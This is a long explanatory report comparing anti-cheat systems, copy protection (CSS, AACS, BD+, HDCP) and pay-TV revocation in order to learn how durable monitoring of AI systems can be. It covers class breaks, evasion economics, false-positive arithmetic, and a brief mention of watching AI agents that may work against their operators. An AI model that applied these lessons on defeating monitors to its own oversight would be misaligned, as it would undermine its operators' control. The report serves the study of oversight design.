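# What anti-cheat, DRM and driver monitoring show about durable AI monitoring

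## Monitors, evaders and how durability is measured

Anti-cheat software, digital rights management (DRM) and driver monitoring all monitor people who may want to break a rule. Anti-cheat software detects or prevents cheating in online games. DRM limits how people can use a digital work they have bought or rented, for instance by blocking playback of a copied film. Driver monitoring began with the tachograph, which records how long and how fast a lorry driver has driven, and now includes cabin cameras that check whether a driver is watching the road.

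In anti-cheat, DRM and driver monitoring, a company or a regulator sets a rule, and some of the people under it will pay to break it. Prices are most visible for game cheats. In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) examined 80 websites that sell them, mostly in Europe and North America, and found subscriptions from $10 to $240 a month. From the sites' traffic and the usual ratio of buyers to visitors in online shops, they estimated 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month. That estimate may be too low, because court records in a lawsuit against one seller showed 5,848 sales of cheats for a single game in 19 months, while their method gave 3,699 at most.

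Companies that run AI models now have monitors too. Some use output classifiers, models that check an AI system's answers and block forbidden ones. They also find and restrict accounts that break their usage policies, and they have begun to watch AI agents in case they work against their operators. The anti-cheat, DRM and driver-monitoring industries have decades of experience with the same basic problem, so their record is some evidence about which designs keep working. In this report, a monitor is any system that watches for forbidden behaviour and can block, report or punish it. An evader is the person or AI model that tries to do the forbidden thing and get away with it.

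### The attacker who owns the machine

Many providers use both client-side and server-side monitors. A client-side monitor runs on the user's own machine and can inspect much of what happens there. An anti-cheat program, for example, can check the game's files for changes, scan other running programs and look for foreign code in memory. A server-side monitor runs on the provider's machines, which the user cannot open or alter, but it has only the data that reaches the server, such as a player's movements and how often the shots hit.

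The trouble with the client side is that the person under watch controls the equipment. Security researchers call this person the man-at-the-end attacker, by analogy with the "man in the middle" who intercepts messages between two honest parties. Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues (2011), in *Software Protection*, described an adversary who can inspect and change both the hardware and the software at will. Such a person might alter a program, extract its secrets or make illegal copies of it. Their examples ran from licence checks in early computer games through media piracy and online cheating to smart electricity meters, which a householder might alter to avoid the bill. They expected no protected program to survive unscathed for long, and concluded that defenders would have to keep renewing their protections. (A lorry driver alone in a cab with a tachograph is in much the same position,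 though their subject was software.)

De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, still hold that complete prevention is impossible with present techniques, because an attacker with enough time and full access will always succeed. They say the realistic aim is to make attacks unprofitable, either by delaying them or by limiting how widely they can be used once they exist.

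The paying customer is much weaker than the all-powerful attacker assumed in the theory. Collins and colleagues point out that a cheat seller cannot expect thousands of buyers to install an altered operating system, so the typical cheater runs ordinary Windows. The anti-cheat software may run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, with powers that the cheat officially lacks. They still found cheats on sale for all 11 games they studied, even though these conditions should allow the defender to win.

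Skilled attackers can serve unskilled customers through a class break, a single break that works against every copy of a system. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) illustrates this with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and opening one does not open the next. A flaw in an electronic hotel lock may let one person make a card that opens every door, then publish the software so that anyone can do the same. Schneier compares the risk with mechanical locks to burglary, which affects a few houses a year, and the risk with electronic locks to a flood, which affects either the whole neighbourhood or nobody. Unlike floods, attackers study the defences and look for the weakness that would gain them the most.

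A defender can shrink a class break in several ways. It can make each copy of a program different, so that an attack on one does not work on the rest. It can also change the program often, or revoke a compromised key, device or account while the others keep working. None of these measures prevents the first break, but each limits how much an attacker gains from it.

### Five measures of durability

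If someone will break any client-side monitor sooner or later, the bare fact of a break is weak evidence that the monitor failed. Five measures give a fuller picture:

1. Time until the first break: how long after release anyone first manages to evade the monitor.
2. Cost of evasion to an ordinary user, in money, effort and the risk of a penalty. What the break cost its inventor matters here mainly through the price that customers pay.
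3. Share of time that evasion tools work. Collins and colleagues followed the status pages of nine cheat sites for 37 days and found average uptimes from 50% for the best-defended game to 98% or more for the weakest.
4. Share of users who evade.
5. Harm averted: the damage that would have occurred without the monitor, less the damage that occurred with it.

Which of these matters most depends on whether the harm happens once or repeatedly. Once someone strips the protection from a film and posts the file, later improvements to the DRM don't help that film. The publisher mostly gains a delay, which is worth paying for when sales are concentrated in the weeks after release. A cheat for an online game has to work every time it is used, and the game's maker may have updated the game since the last time.

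Javelin, the anti-cheat system in Electronic Arts' (EA) shooter Battlefield 6, failed on the first measure before the game went on sale in October 2025. It blocked more than 1.2 million cheat attempts during the public test, but EA still had to ban some players who were streaming their cheats live. After the launch, the EA community manager EA_Leeuw conceded in a post titled *Battlefield 6* that people can get round every barrier. Javelin looks good on harm. EA prefers to judge itself by its "match infection rate", the percentage of matches affected by at least one cheater, arguing that a ban does little for players whose match the cheater has already ruined. This rate averaged about 2% in the week after launch.

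The 2% figure measures the harm that remained with Javelin running. Nobody ran the game without it, so the amount of harm it prevented is unknown. The closest thing to a baseline is the public test, during which the share of clean matches rose from 93.1% to nearly 98%. That change happened over a few days with no comparison group, so it is weak evidence that Javelin caused it.

The fourth and fifth measures can also differ widely. Suppose a match holds 64 players and cheaters join matches at random. If 1% of players cheat, the chance that a match has no cheater is 0.99^64, or about 53%, so nearly half of all matches have at least one. For an infection rate of 2%, only about one player in 3,200 could be a cheater. A small share of evaders can therefore spoil a game for most of its regular players.

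EA also publishes the share of known cheat programs, devices, sellers and communities that have run into trouble. At launch it was 96% (183 of 190). EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026) report on May gave 92% (101 of 110), in a month that ended with about 5% of matches affected. By September the share was back at 96% (107 of 111), according to *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (Kicevski, 2026), yet the infection rate was 3.41%, well above its launch level. The count is loose because it includes both sellers that post a detection notice and sellers that have shut down. Customers may also move to the few products that still work. Totals of blocked attempts, like the one in Kicevski's headline, are even harder to interpret, because one persistent person can make many attempts.

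The May figures also show roughly how long a single improvement lasts. EA had held back several new detections and switched them on together when competitive ranked play began on May 12. The infection rate fell from 5.61% on May 11 to 3.14% on May 19. Around then, most cheat developers switched to a bypass for a hardware requirement that EA had been enforcing leniently, and the rate climbed back to 5.09% by the end of the month. The new detections held for about a week by the first measure, but they still had value by the fifth because players had cleaner matches for most of the rest of May.

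### Why rare cheating makes for wrong bans

A monitor can also fail by flagging too many innocent people (false positives). The UT Austin lecture *Intrusion Detection* warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a detector or turn it off.

Take 1,000,000 users of whom 1% cheat, and a detector that catches 95% of cheaters and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent. It makes 9,500 correct flags (95% of 10,000) and 990 wrong ones (0.1% of 990,000), so about 9% of its flags are wrong. Now leave the detector exactly as it is and let cheating become rarer:

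| Cheaters per million users | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| 100 | 95 | about 1,000 | 91% |

In general, if $p$ is the share of users who cheat, $d$ the share of cheaters caught and $f$ the share of innocent users flagged, then

$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + dp}.$$

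When $p$ is small, the share of flags that are wrong depends much more on $f$ than on the catch rate. With 100 cheaters per million, raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% still leaves 91% of flags wrong. To get back to about 9%, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to one innocent user in 100,000. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* reached the same conclusion for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins, finding that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate limits their performance. The UT Austin lecture gives the example of a less accurate detector that classifies both attacks and normal traffic correctly 90% of the time. If 1% of traffic is hostile, about 92% of its alarms are false.

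When a monitor deters most cheaters, a larger share of its remaining flags are wrong. The usual remedy is a second check before any punishment. If a reviewer confirms 90% of the real cheaters in the bottom row and clears 99% of the innocent, about 86 correct flags and 10 wrong ones remain. This works only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's, and a reviewer who looks at the same misleading evidence tends to make the same error.

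Published error rates are often too vague to put into the formula. EA's *Raising the Bar* (2026) reports that Javelin has a false-positive rate below 1% and protects 57.1 million players, but it doesn't state what the 1% is a share of. If it is a share of innocent players, up to about 571,000 people could be false positives. If it is a share of bans, the number could be much smaller. EA acknowledges that it could ban more people faster, but at the risk of banning legitimate players.

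Real errors also tend to arrive in batches, which the arithmetic above does not show. In 2010 the games company Valve wrongly banned 12,000 players over two weeks because of an unusual combination of conditions while its Steam store was updating a game. The Register's *Valve unbans 12,000 Steam 'cheaters'* (2010) reported that Valve restored the accounts and gave each player two free copies of another game. *Apex Legends Reverses About 1,000 Incorrect Bans After Anti-Cheat Error* (Kicevski, 2026) reported that an update to the shooter on November 18, 2026 led to about 1,000 mistaken bans. By the next day, it reported, the developer had switched off the faulty detection and reversed them all. These are class breaks in reverse, where one fault in the monitor affects every innocent user who meets some condition. An operator that can undo a whole batch quickly can tolerate more mistakes than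 one whose penalties are hard to lift.

### What the historical record leaves out

There is more evidence about systems that survived than about those that failed. Collins and colleagues chose their games from the most popular shooters and excluded cheat sites that were outdated or had little traffic. That was sensible for a study of the current market, but it would leave out any game whose players had left because of cheaters and any cheat seller that a good monitor had put out of business. They also did not test server-side checks, so their ranking covers only the defences that run on the user's machine.

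Companies also keep their methods secret because evaders read what they publish. Academic research only partly fills this gap. De Sutter and colleagues reviewed 571 papers on hiding the workings of software from attackers, or on undoing such protection, and found no generally accepted way to measure how strong a protection is. Only seven of the papers both proposed a new technique and tested how an opponent might respond to it. This is a serious weakness in the evidence on durability, which depends mostly on how opponents respond.

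PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* discussed players' question of how EA can know what share of cheaters it stops when it cannot find the most successful ones. In its *Battlefield 6* (2026) report on January, EA answered that the infection rate includes suspects as well as confirmed cheaters, using signals such as player reports that would not justify a ban. This helps, but it makes the figure hard to interpret, because the rate can rise when detection improves. The rate rose from 2.38% to 3.60% during January, and EA attributed part of the increase to its new ability to detect six "stealth" cheats designed to avoid notice.

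EA also revises the rate as evidence comes in. It lowered the figure for the last day of December 2025 from 3.09% to 2.28% and raised the one for the start of June from 5.09% to 5.52% (EA, 2026). In August it changed the definition, after finding that players were reporting highly skilled opponents, especially those in vehicles, as cheats. EA's Season 4 update for *Battlefield 6* (2026) describes one account that had reported virtually everyone in every match it played. The new definition excludes players who are repeatedly reported but never trigger any other signal and repeatedly pass manual review. This change alone cut the figure for the end of June from 6.59% to 4.62%, according to *Battlefield 6's July Anti-Cheat Rate Peaked at 5.74%* (Kicevski, 2026). The correction is probably right, and EA published both versions side by side, but it is larger than most of the monthly changes the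 rate is meant to track.

Sellers' prices and uptimes do not depend on what the monitor detected, so they are a useful check on the operator's own numbers. They are biased too, because sellers have an incentive to advertise their products as working. When both sides' figures move together, they are much stronger evidence than either set alone, but for most systems only one set exists.

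## Copy protection on discs and pay television, 1996 to 2010

Film studios were reluctant to sell films digitally without copy protection. In 1996 electronics and computer companies designed the Content Scramble System (CSS) for them. CSS encrypts the film on a DVD so that only a licensed player can show it. The first discs went on sale in 1997. In the autumn of 1999 people began to circulate DeCSS, a free program that copied the film from a DVD to a hard disk. Nobody ever repaired CSS, although its designers had planned for a leaked key.

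### Why nobody could repair CSS

A single disc key locks the film on each DVD, and the disc carries about 400 encrypted copies of that key. Every licensed player holds a secret player key that decrypts one of the copies. *Critique of DVD CCA's claims about DeCSS* (Bogk, 2000) explains that this design was meant to let the studios leave the matching copy off all future discs if a player key became public. The compromised player would then be unable to play new films, while other players kept working.

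In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted a key from a Windows player program. The appeal judge in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (Newman, 2001) noted that Johansen seemed to want a player for Linux, which had no licensed one.

The computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out in *Next-Gen DVD Encryption*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), that CSS had only a few device identities, each shared by a large number of players. Blacklisting the leaked key would therefore have broken many honest customers' machines. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2003), in *Self-Protecting Digital Content*, doubted that customers would have accepted the loss of a major manufacturer's players even if the cryptography had been sound.

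The cryptography was also weak. Bogk reported that very soon after DeCSS appeared, analysts could decrypt a disc in under 20 seconds without a player key. Only a new cipher could fix this, but the old one was built into every player, and most players had no connection through which the studios could update them. People who already owned a DVD player could not have played discs that used a new cipher.

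Kocher and colleagues at the security firm Cryptography Research blamed the incentives. Manufacturers paid for the security in their players, but only the studios benefited. Some manufacturers even seemed to weaken their own products on purpose. Many players had a hidden button sequence that switched off region coding, which stops a disc bought on one continent from playing on another, and the sequence helped sell them. Cryptography Research eventually stopped auditing CSS players because manufacturers only wanted a document showing that their player was not the least secure on the market.

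CSS therefore lasted about two years by the first of the five measures of durability. The studios' losses from the break are much less clear. The trial court had only indirect evidence that DeCSS had led to any piracy, and Bogk pointed out that people could already copy DVDs without it. He thought the player keys mainly gave the DVD consortium power over manufacturers, since it could threaten to revoke the key of any company that ignored its rules. If he was right, DeCSS did more damage to the licensing system than to film sales.

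### A law against tools

The studios also had a new law, the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which bans circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It separately bans trafficking in tools that circumvent controls on access or copying. A tool falls under the ban if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if someone markets it for that use. Exceptions include encryption research and making programs work together. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also exempt people from the ban on circumvention if it would harm their lawful uses, but cannot exempt them from the bans on tools.

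Hundreds of websites were offering DeCSS by the end of 1999, and some refused the industry's demands to take it down. In January 2000 eight studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, who had posted the program with an article about it. The trial court ordered him to remove it and later to stop linking to other copies, and the appeal court upheld the order in 2001. Corley had argued that CSS did not "effectively" control access, because a teenager had broken it so easily, but the trial judge dismissed this as spurious. The ruling gave weak access controls the same legal protection as strong ones, so a cheap system was worth more to the studios than its technical quality would suggest.

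Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, doubted that such laws could work. Reverse engineering would have to be illegal everywhere, because one person in one country can write a tool for the whole world. That person can also stay anonymous, and an arrest does not remove the copies already in circulation. He did expect legal threats to slow the spread of the tools and keep them out of mainstream software, which is roughly what happened. The company 321 Studios sold DVD-copying programs in ordinary American shops until it lost in court in early 2004, and it closed that summer. Free tools remained easy to find for those who looked, but the law made evasion harder for customers who would only have bought such a program off a shelf.

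The DMCA also affected people who tested protections. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a forum of music and electronics companies, wanted portable players to check recordings for a watermark, an inaudible signal, and refuse to play unauthorized music. In September 2000 it invited the public to defeat its candidate technologies and offered up to $10,000 for each success. A team led by Felten reported that it had defeated all four watermarks within the three weeks allowed. The team gave up its claim to the prize so it could publish, but withdrew its paper from a conference in April 2001 after an industry letter warned of legal action. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* notes that the episode produced no definitive court ruling on the Act. Felten's team presented the work that August. By then SDMI had failed to agree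 on any of the candidates and had gone dormant.

The public test revealed the weakness before SDMI had put watermark detectors into millions of players, where they would have been as hard to replace as CSS. Few operators of monitors have run a public test like this. The legal threat made taking part in another one less attractive to researchers.

### One copy supplies everyone

The best-known argument against copy protection came from inside a company that sold it. In 2002 four Microsoft researchers, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, set out why stronger protection might make little difference. By "darknet" they meant all the ways in which people share digital works without permission, from floppy disks passed between friends to file-sharing programs. (The word now usually refers to hidden parts of the internet.) They started from three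 assumptions:

1. Some fraction of users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form that permits copying.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users.

If all three hold, one unprotected copy is enough for the work to spread without its protection. The people who download it never encounter the DRM, so it does not matter how hard it is to break. CSS is a special case, because the tool that broke it spread through the darknet along with the films. But the argument does not require a class break, and would still hold if every disc had its own unbreakable lock and a single insider at a film laboratory leaked one copy.

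The first assumption is demanding for a defender, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a film sells five million discs and one buyer in a million is able and willing to release a copy. If buyers act independently, the chance that nobody releases it is about $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. To raise that chance to 50%, the share of such buyers would have to fall to about one in seven million. No system in this period came close to that share for popular works.

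The third assumption was much weaker in 2002, when Biddle and colleagues wrote that most users still had 56-kilobit modems. At that speed, a 4-megabyte song takes about ten minutes to download, a 4.7-gigabyte DVD takes almost eight days, and a version compressed to 700 megabytes takes more than a day. They therefore judged that file sharing was excellent for music, but that only a very determined or price-sensitive person would download a film when a rental cost a few dollars. A 10-megabit connection can download the full DVD in about an hour. Slow connections are probably part of the reason DVDs sold extremely well after DeCSS.

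The argument also depends on people being able to find the copies, which the three assumptions leave out. Biddle and colleagues treated search as one of five things a darknet needs, along with a way to put works in, a network to carry them, devices to play them and storage. Search was the easiest of these to attack in court. Music sites on central servers soon disappeared from the mainstream because their hosts gave in to legal letters. Napster, a file-sharing service that started in 1999, left the songs on its users' computers but kept a central index. Courts ordered it to block searches, first for particular works and then for all copyrighted works, and its users gradually left as the index shrank.

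Gnutella, the next popular network, had no central index, but a small group of generous users supplied most of the files while the majority only downloaded. Rights holders could identify and sue those suppliers. Biddle and colleagues thought lawsuits might eventually push sharing back into small circles of friends. In that case, they argued, even a DRM system with a class break would be highly effective, because a break in one circle would reach the others slowly or not at all.

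Sharing never retreated that far. Public indexes for newer file-sharing networks kept reappearing in other countries and under other names after courts closed them. Still, even when an illegal copy was free, finding a good one took some time and carried some risk of a fake file or a virus. Publishers could influence that time and risk through the courts, and they could set the price and convenience of the legal version themselves. Biddle and colleagues advised sellers to compete on convenience and low cost. They thought a shop would probably earn more by selling songs without DRM, because a protected song is less useful than an illegal copy.

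They also dismissed the SDMI idea of having every player check for a watermark. Customers would prefer players without the check, and every detector would contain a secret that someone would extract. An evader who owns a detector can also keep altering a copy until the detector no longer finds the mark. They viewed fingerprints more favorably. These are hidden marks that identify the buyer and that only the publisher can read, so someone who tries to erase one can't tell whether it worked and may learn that it failed only when a lawyer contacts them. Kocher and colleagues proposed a very similar technique, which they called forensic marking, to identify the player a pirate had used. Buyers who pool several differently marked copies can damage the marks, but withholding the detector keeps evaders from testing whether a mark is gone, which strengthening the watermark cannot do.

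### Designing for repair

Kocher and colleagues accepted that attackers would break any widely used system, so they argued that copy protection should be designed to recover after a break. Their model was credit cards. The magnetic stripe was insecure, but the card networks kept fraud below 0.1% of transactions by watching for trouble and responding to it. Kocher and colleagues had an interest in this conclusion, because they were selling a system that worked this way and had applied for patents on it, but the history of CSS supports it.

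Pay television already had much of what such a design needs. A subscriber's receiver takes a smart card, whose chip holds the secrets for decrypting the channels. The operator can send new data to every card over the air, and it can mail out new cards if new data can't fix the old ones. It can also withhold future broadcasts, which evaders want as well as today's.

In the weeks before January 21, 2001, the American satellite broadcaster DirecTV sent small, apparently harmless pieces of code to its subscribers' cards. That evening, a Sunday one week before the Super Bowl, it used the assembled code to identify and permanently disable cards that people had altered to receive channels without paying. Hobbyists estimated that it disabled 98% of the altered cards of that generation, but nobody audited their estimates. Some owners later got disabled cards working again with extra equipment, and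 the newer cards had weaknesses of their own, so DirecTV replaced them over the next few years.

Much of the effect came from the timing. If DirecTV had switched on each piece as it arrived, the sellers of altered cards could have studied and countered it. By waiting, DirecTV hit most evaders at once, when they particularly wanted the service, and some of them presumably decided that a subscription was less trouble. DirecTV was less careful in court. It sued thousands of people who had bought card-programming equipment, some of whom said they used it lawfully. In 2004 it agreed to stop suing people merely for possessing general-purpose devices.

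Switching off cards one at a time through cryptography was harder. An operator could in principle change the broadcast key so that only the remaining subscribers could compute the new one. But according to Kogan, Shavitt and Wool, in *A Practical Revocation Scheme for Broadcast Encryption Using Smartcards*, one leading scheme could revoke only about 100 pirates with the smart cards of the time before the operator had to replace every card. Satellite services were also more exposed than cable because a satellite sends the same signal to millions of homes, and Biddle and colleagues observed that an operator's possible loss grows with the number of customers who share a key.

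### How to exclude a thousand players out of a million

The requirements are stricter for disc players, which may never go online and may store nothing from one disc to the next. Each new disc must therefore carry enough information for every player that has not been revoked to work out the disc key, while revoked players must be unable to do so even if their owners combine all the players' secret keys. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech's *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (2001) introduced an efficient solution, the subset-difference method.

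The playback devices are arranged in a tree, like the entrants in a knockout tournament. Pairs of devices join at a branching point, pairs of pairs join at the next one, and so on up to a single root. A "subset difference" is the set of all devices below one branching point, except those below some lower point on the same branch. Each subset difference has its own key, which only its members can compute.

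For example, an operator may want to exclude devices 3 and 6 from a tree of eight. The first half of the tree without device 3 is {1, 2, 4}, and the second half without device 6 is {5, 7, 8}. Together, these two subsets contain every device except 3 and 6, so the disc needs only two encrypted copies of the disc key. A simpler scheme that allows only complete branches of the tree would need four copies, one each for {1, 2}, {4}, {5} and {7, 8}.

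The number of copies is at most $2r-1$, where $r$ is the number of revoked devices. The lines of the tree that connect the revoked devices to the root merge at no more than $r-1$ points. These merging points divide the lines into stretches, and the method needs at most one subset for each stretch. The lower end of each stretch is either a revoked device or a merging point, so there are at most $r + (r-1) = 2r-1$ stretches. Excluding devices 1 and 3 in the example takes the maximum of three subsets: {2}, {4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}.

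The difficulty is storage, because each device belongs to so many possible subsets. With a million devices, each would have to store millions of keys if the keys were all independent. Naor and colleagues instead let devices compute most of their keys. The system gives the top of every branch a random label, and a one-way function turns each label into a key and two new labels for the points below it. Anyone who has a label can therefore derive the labels and keys beneath it, but not those above it. A device receives the labels of the points that branch directly off its own path to the root. From these it can derive the key of every subset that contains it, but it learns nothing useful about the subsets that exclude it.

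A branch that is $k$ levels high contributes $k$ such labels. Adding these up over all the branches that contain a device, and adding one key for the case in which nobody is revoked, gives the amount each device stores when there are $n$ devices:

$$1 + \sum_{k=1}^{\log_2 n} k = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log_2 n)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n + 1.$$

For 1,048,576 devices, $\log_2 n$ is 20 and the total is 200 + 10 + 1 = 211. If 1,000 devices are revoked, the possible designs compare as follows:

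| Method | Encrypted keys on each disc, at most | Keys stored in each device |
|---|---|---|
| A separate key for every device | 1,047,576 | 1 |
| Complete branches only | about 10,000 | 21 |
| Subset difference | 1,999 | 211 |

In simulations with randomly chosen devices, the average was about 1.25 keys per revoked device, or 1,250 keys for 1,000 devices, compared with a maximum of 1,999. With 16-byte keys, even the maximum takes up only about 32 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of a disc that holds a film. Naor and colleagues calculated that the 3 megabytes set aside for revocation data on DVD-Audio discs would allow up to 250,000 revocations, compared with about 10,000 under the method then in use.

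Their paper also describes how to trace a leaked key. The operator tries specially prepared discs in an illegal player and observes which ones it can open, without having to take the player apart. In the fuller version of 2002, Naor and colleagues added that the method protects the legal channel and does not cover pirates who build a separate one. It therefore does not cover file sharing.

### AACS and the ninety-day wait

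The next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, used this method in the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). AACS had room for about two billion device identities, so the authority could revoke a single player without affecting others. Felten thought AACS was very competently designed, but he predicted that it would not stop file sharing. If someone extracts a key and uses it privately to copy films, the authority has no illegal player to examine and may not know which key to revoke.

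The first serious leaks came from programs that play discs on a PC. Each hardware player had its own set of keys, a spokesman for the licensing authority, AACS LA, told reporters, according to CDRinfo. Copies of a software player shared theirs. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) noted that immediate revocation would have left law-abiding customers unable to play discs, so AACS LA had the software companies reissue their players first. It announced that customers could refresh their keys through an online update, and that manufacturers could see whether they had done so before new discs carried the revocation. Corel, one of the software companies, told its customers that they would no longer be able to play high-definition discs unless they installed the free patch, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *DVD Security Group Says It Fixed Flaws* (2007). A journalist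 quoted by the EFF, a digital rights group, called the process "a blunt instrument" because it affected every user of the software, whatever they had done.

Still, the repair that had been impossible with CSS worked as designed, and people who got the new discs early found that the leaked keys no longer opened them. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reports that the discs were due in shops on May 22, 2007, about three months after the first player key had leaked, largely because manufacturers were entitled to ninety days' notice. On May 17, SlySoft, an Antiguan company that sold copying software, released an update that could copy them. SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until the authority had revoked all the others. The authority could find and revoke this key too, but only after another ninety days.

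Schneier (2007), in *More AACS Cracking*, had written in February that both formats were built to expect breaks and that their recovery would be the interesting part. Felten reduced the contest to a formula in Princeton CITP's *AACS*. Suppose attackers need an average time $C$ to compromise another player, and the extra revenue that protection brings fades over a disc's commercial lifetime $L$. If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep roughly

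$$\frac{C}{C+L}$$

of the revenue that perfect protection would have added. If a new break takes three weeks and a disc's commercial lifetime is twelve, they keep 20%. If it takes 36 weeks, they keep 75%. Felten had no good data for either quantity, but guessed that $C$ would be weeks and $L$ months.

The formula shows why a defender can gain as much by making the product's value fade faster as by making breaks slower. Denuvo, a later protection for PC games, built its business on this point. But the formula overstates how well AACS works, because it assumes the authority can revoke a player as soon as an attacker uses it. With a ninety-day wait before revocation, attackers can decrypt every disc released during the wait from its first day. If they always have another key ready when the wait ends, the studios gain no revenue from the protection, even though the cryptography works perfectly.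 The formula also counts only the revenue that protection adds, which Felten warned could be negative. He and a colleague could not play their own HD DVDs on their computers, because the AACS rules did not accept the video cards.

### BD+ and replaceable code

Keys were the only part of AACS that the studios could easily change. Kocher and colleagues wanted to make the security program replaceable too, by putting it on the disc. The player would contain only a simple virtual machine, a standard environment that runs whatever program the disc supplies. That program could check the player for signs of tampering and refuse to decode the film if it found any. When attackers defeated one program, the studio could write a better one for its next film without anyone needing a new player. This design would also put the cost of security on the studio, which had a reason to pay for it.

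Blu-ray adopted the idea under the name BD+, which Rambus' *About SPDC* traces to the work of Kocher's firm. HEXUS reported that some of its backers said it could last ten years without being broken. *SlySoft cracks first generation BD+ encryption schemes* (Bender, 2008) reported that by March 2008 SlySoft was selling software that copied most BD+ discs, although the newest title was still protected. BD+'s designers had expected a cycle of breaks and fixes. The licensing documents quoted in BetaNews' *Some Blu-ray BD+ Equipped Discs Now Duplicable, But For How Long?* provided for new code after each confirmed break.

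A new generation of BD+ programs had shut out both SlySoft and a volunteer project by December 2008, but SlySoft caught up at the start of January. The studios then began using a different program for each disc master, so SlySoft had to add support one film at a time, using files its customers sent in. This account comes from *BD+ Resealed Once Again*, a submission to the news site Slashdot by the reader IamTheRealMike, who judged the studios' last change largely ineffective.

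Because every disc carried different code, SlySoft had to do many smaller jobs instead of one class break. This raised its costs and sometimes protected a new film for a few more days or weeks, but once SlySoft broke a film's protection, that film could be copied from then on.

### HDCP and the leaked master secret

Revocation depends on the defender keeping its own secrets safe. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel designed, encrypts the signal on the cable between a player and a screen. Its licensing body calculated every device's keys from one master secret and published lists of revoked devices that players were supposed to refuse. Cryptographers had warned in 2001 that the keys of a few dozen devices would be enough to reconstruct the master secret. In September 2010 someone anonymously posted the master secret online, and Intel confirmed within days that it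 was genuine.

A revocation list is useless once HDCP's master secret has leaked. HDCP identifies each device by a 40-digit binary number with exactly 20 ones, which allows about 138 billion identities. Anyone with the secret can produce working keys for any of them, including those that belong to real televisions, so a pirate device whose identity is on the list can switch to another. A player could keep out all pirate devices only by refusing every screen, because nothing in their keys distinguishes them from legitimate ones. The licensing body introduced a new version with different cryptography, but hundreds of millions of existing devices still needed the old one.

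AACS resisted one form of this danger, because an attacker who extracted the labels from any number of players could not use them to work out the labels of the rest. A leak of the central labels would still have been as damaging as the leak at Intel. A defender who depends on revocation therefore has to guard the root secret far better than any single device, and needs a plan for replacing it that keeps customers' existing devices working.

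The HDCP leak did modest practical damage. Intel argued that pirates would have to build hardware to exploit it, and threatened to sue anyone who did. Copiers also had little reason to capture video from the cable, because they could already copy films directly from the discs.

### Sony BMG's hidden software

Record companies had a harder problem than film studios. The music CD dates from 1982 and has no encryption, so any protection had to come from software that the disc installed on the customer's computer. On October 31, 2005, Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, revealed that copy-protected CDs from Sony BMG installed a program that hid itself from the computer's owner, like a rootkit, which intruders use to conceal their presence. The program could also hide other software. Virus writers soon exploited this, as did cheaters in the online game World of Warcraft, who hid their tools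 from the game's own monitor.

Sony BMG's first removal tool created another security hole. In mid-November the company stopped making the discs and recalled those in shops. It had made about 4.7 million, covering 52 albums, and customers had bought roughly 2.1 million. Customers and the state of Texas then sued. In 2007 Sony BMG settled with the US Federal Trade Commission, agreeing among other things to pay up to $150 to customers whose computers had been damaged.

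According to the darknet argument, the program had almost no chance of reducing piracy, because one copy made on a computer that the software did not affect could supply everyone else. Only paying customers got the rootkit, since the illegal downloads were clean files. DirecTV had also secretly sent code to equipment in people's homes, but that code ran on a card that controlled access to the service, and it targeted cards that somebody had altered. Sony BMG put its code on general-purpose computers and took more control of them than copy protection needed.

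### From protected files to streaming accounts

Online music shops had used DRM from the start because the record companies insisted on it. In an open letter of February 2007, Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, pointed out that DRM covered only a small share of the music sold. Online shops had sold under 2 billion protected songs in 2006, while the record companies themselves had sold over 20 billion without protection on CDs. Jobs had an interest in making this argument, because critics in Europe were objecting that songs from Apple's iTunes shop would play only on Apple's devices, but the comparison was hard to dispute. EMI began to sell unprotected songs through Apple that spring, at a higher price. Amazon opened a music shop without DRM in September and was selling music from all four major record companies by January 2008. In January 2009 Apple announced that its whole music catalogue would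 be free of DRM within months.

The record companies also had a commercial reason to drop DRM. It had tied customers to Apple, and dropping it could help Amazon compete. Their decision therefore does not prove that they thought DRM had failed against piracy. Dropping it also did not stop the fall in worldwide revenue from recorded music, which continued until about 2014 and reversed only as paid streaming grew.

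Instead of selling copies of songs, streaming services such as Spotify, which opened in 2008, gave subscribers access to millions of them for a monthly fee or in return for listening to advertisements. Subscribers could search for a song in seconds and play it on any of their devices, while an illegal collection was free but took work to build and maintain. Streaming companies still encrypt their files, and people still copy songs and films from them, but using the service now depends on an account that the provider checks on its own servers. The provider can close an account or limit how many people use it at once without changing anything on the customer's machine.

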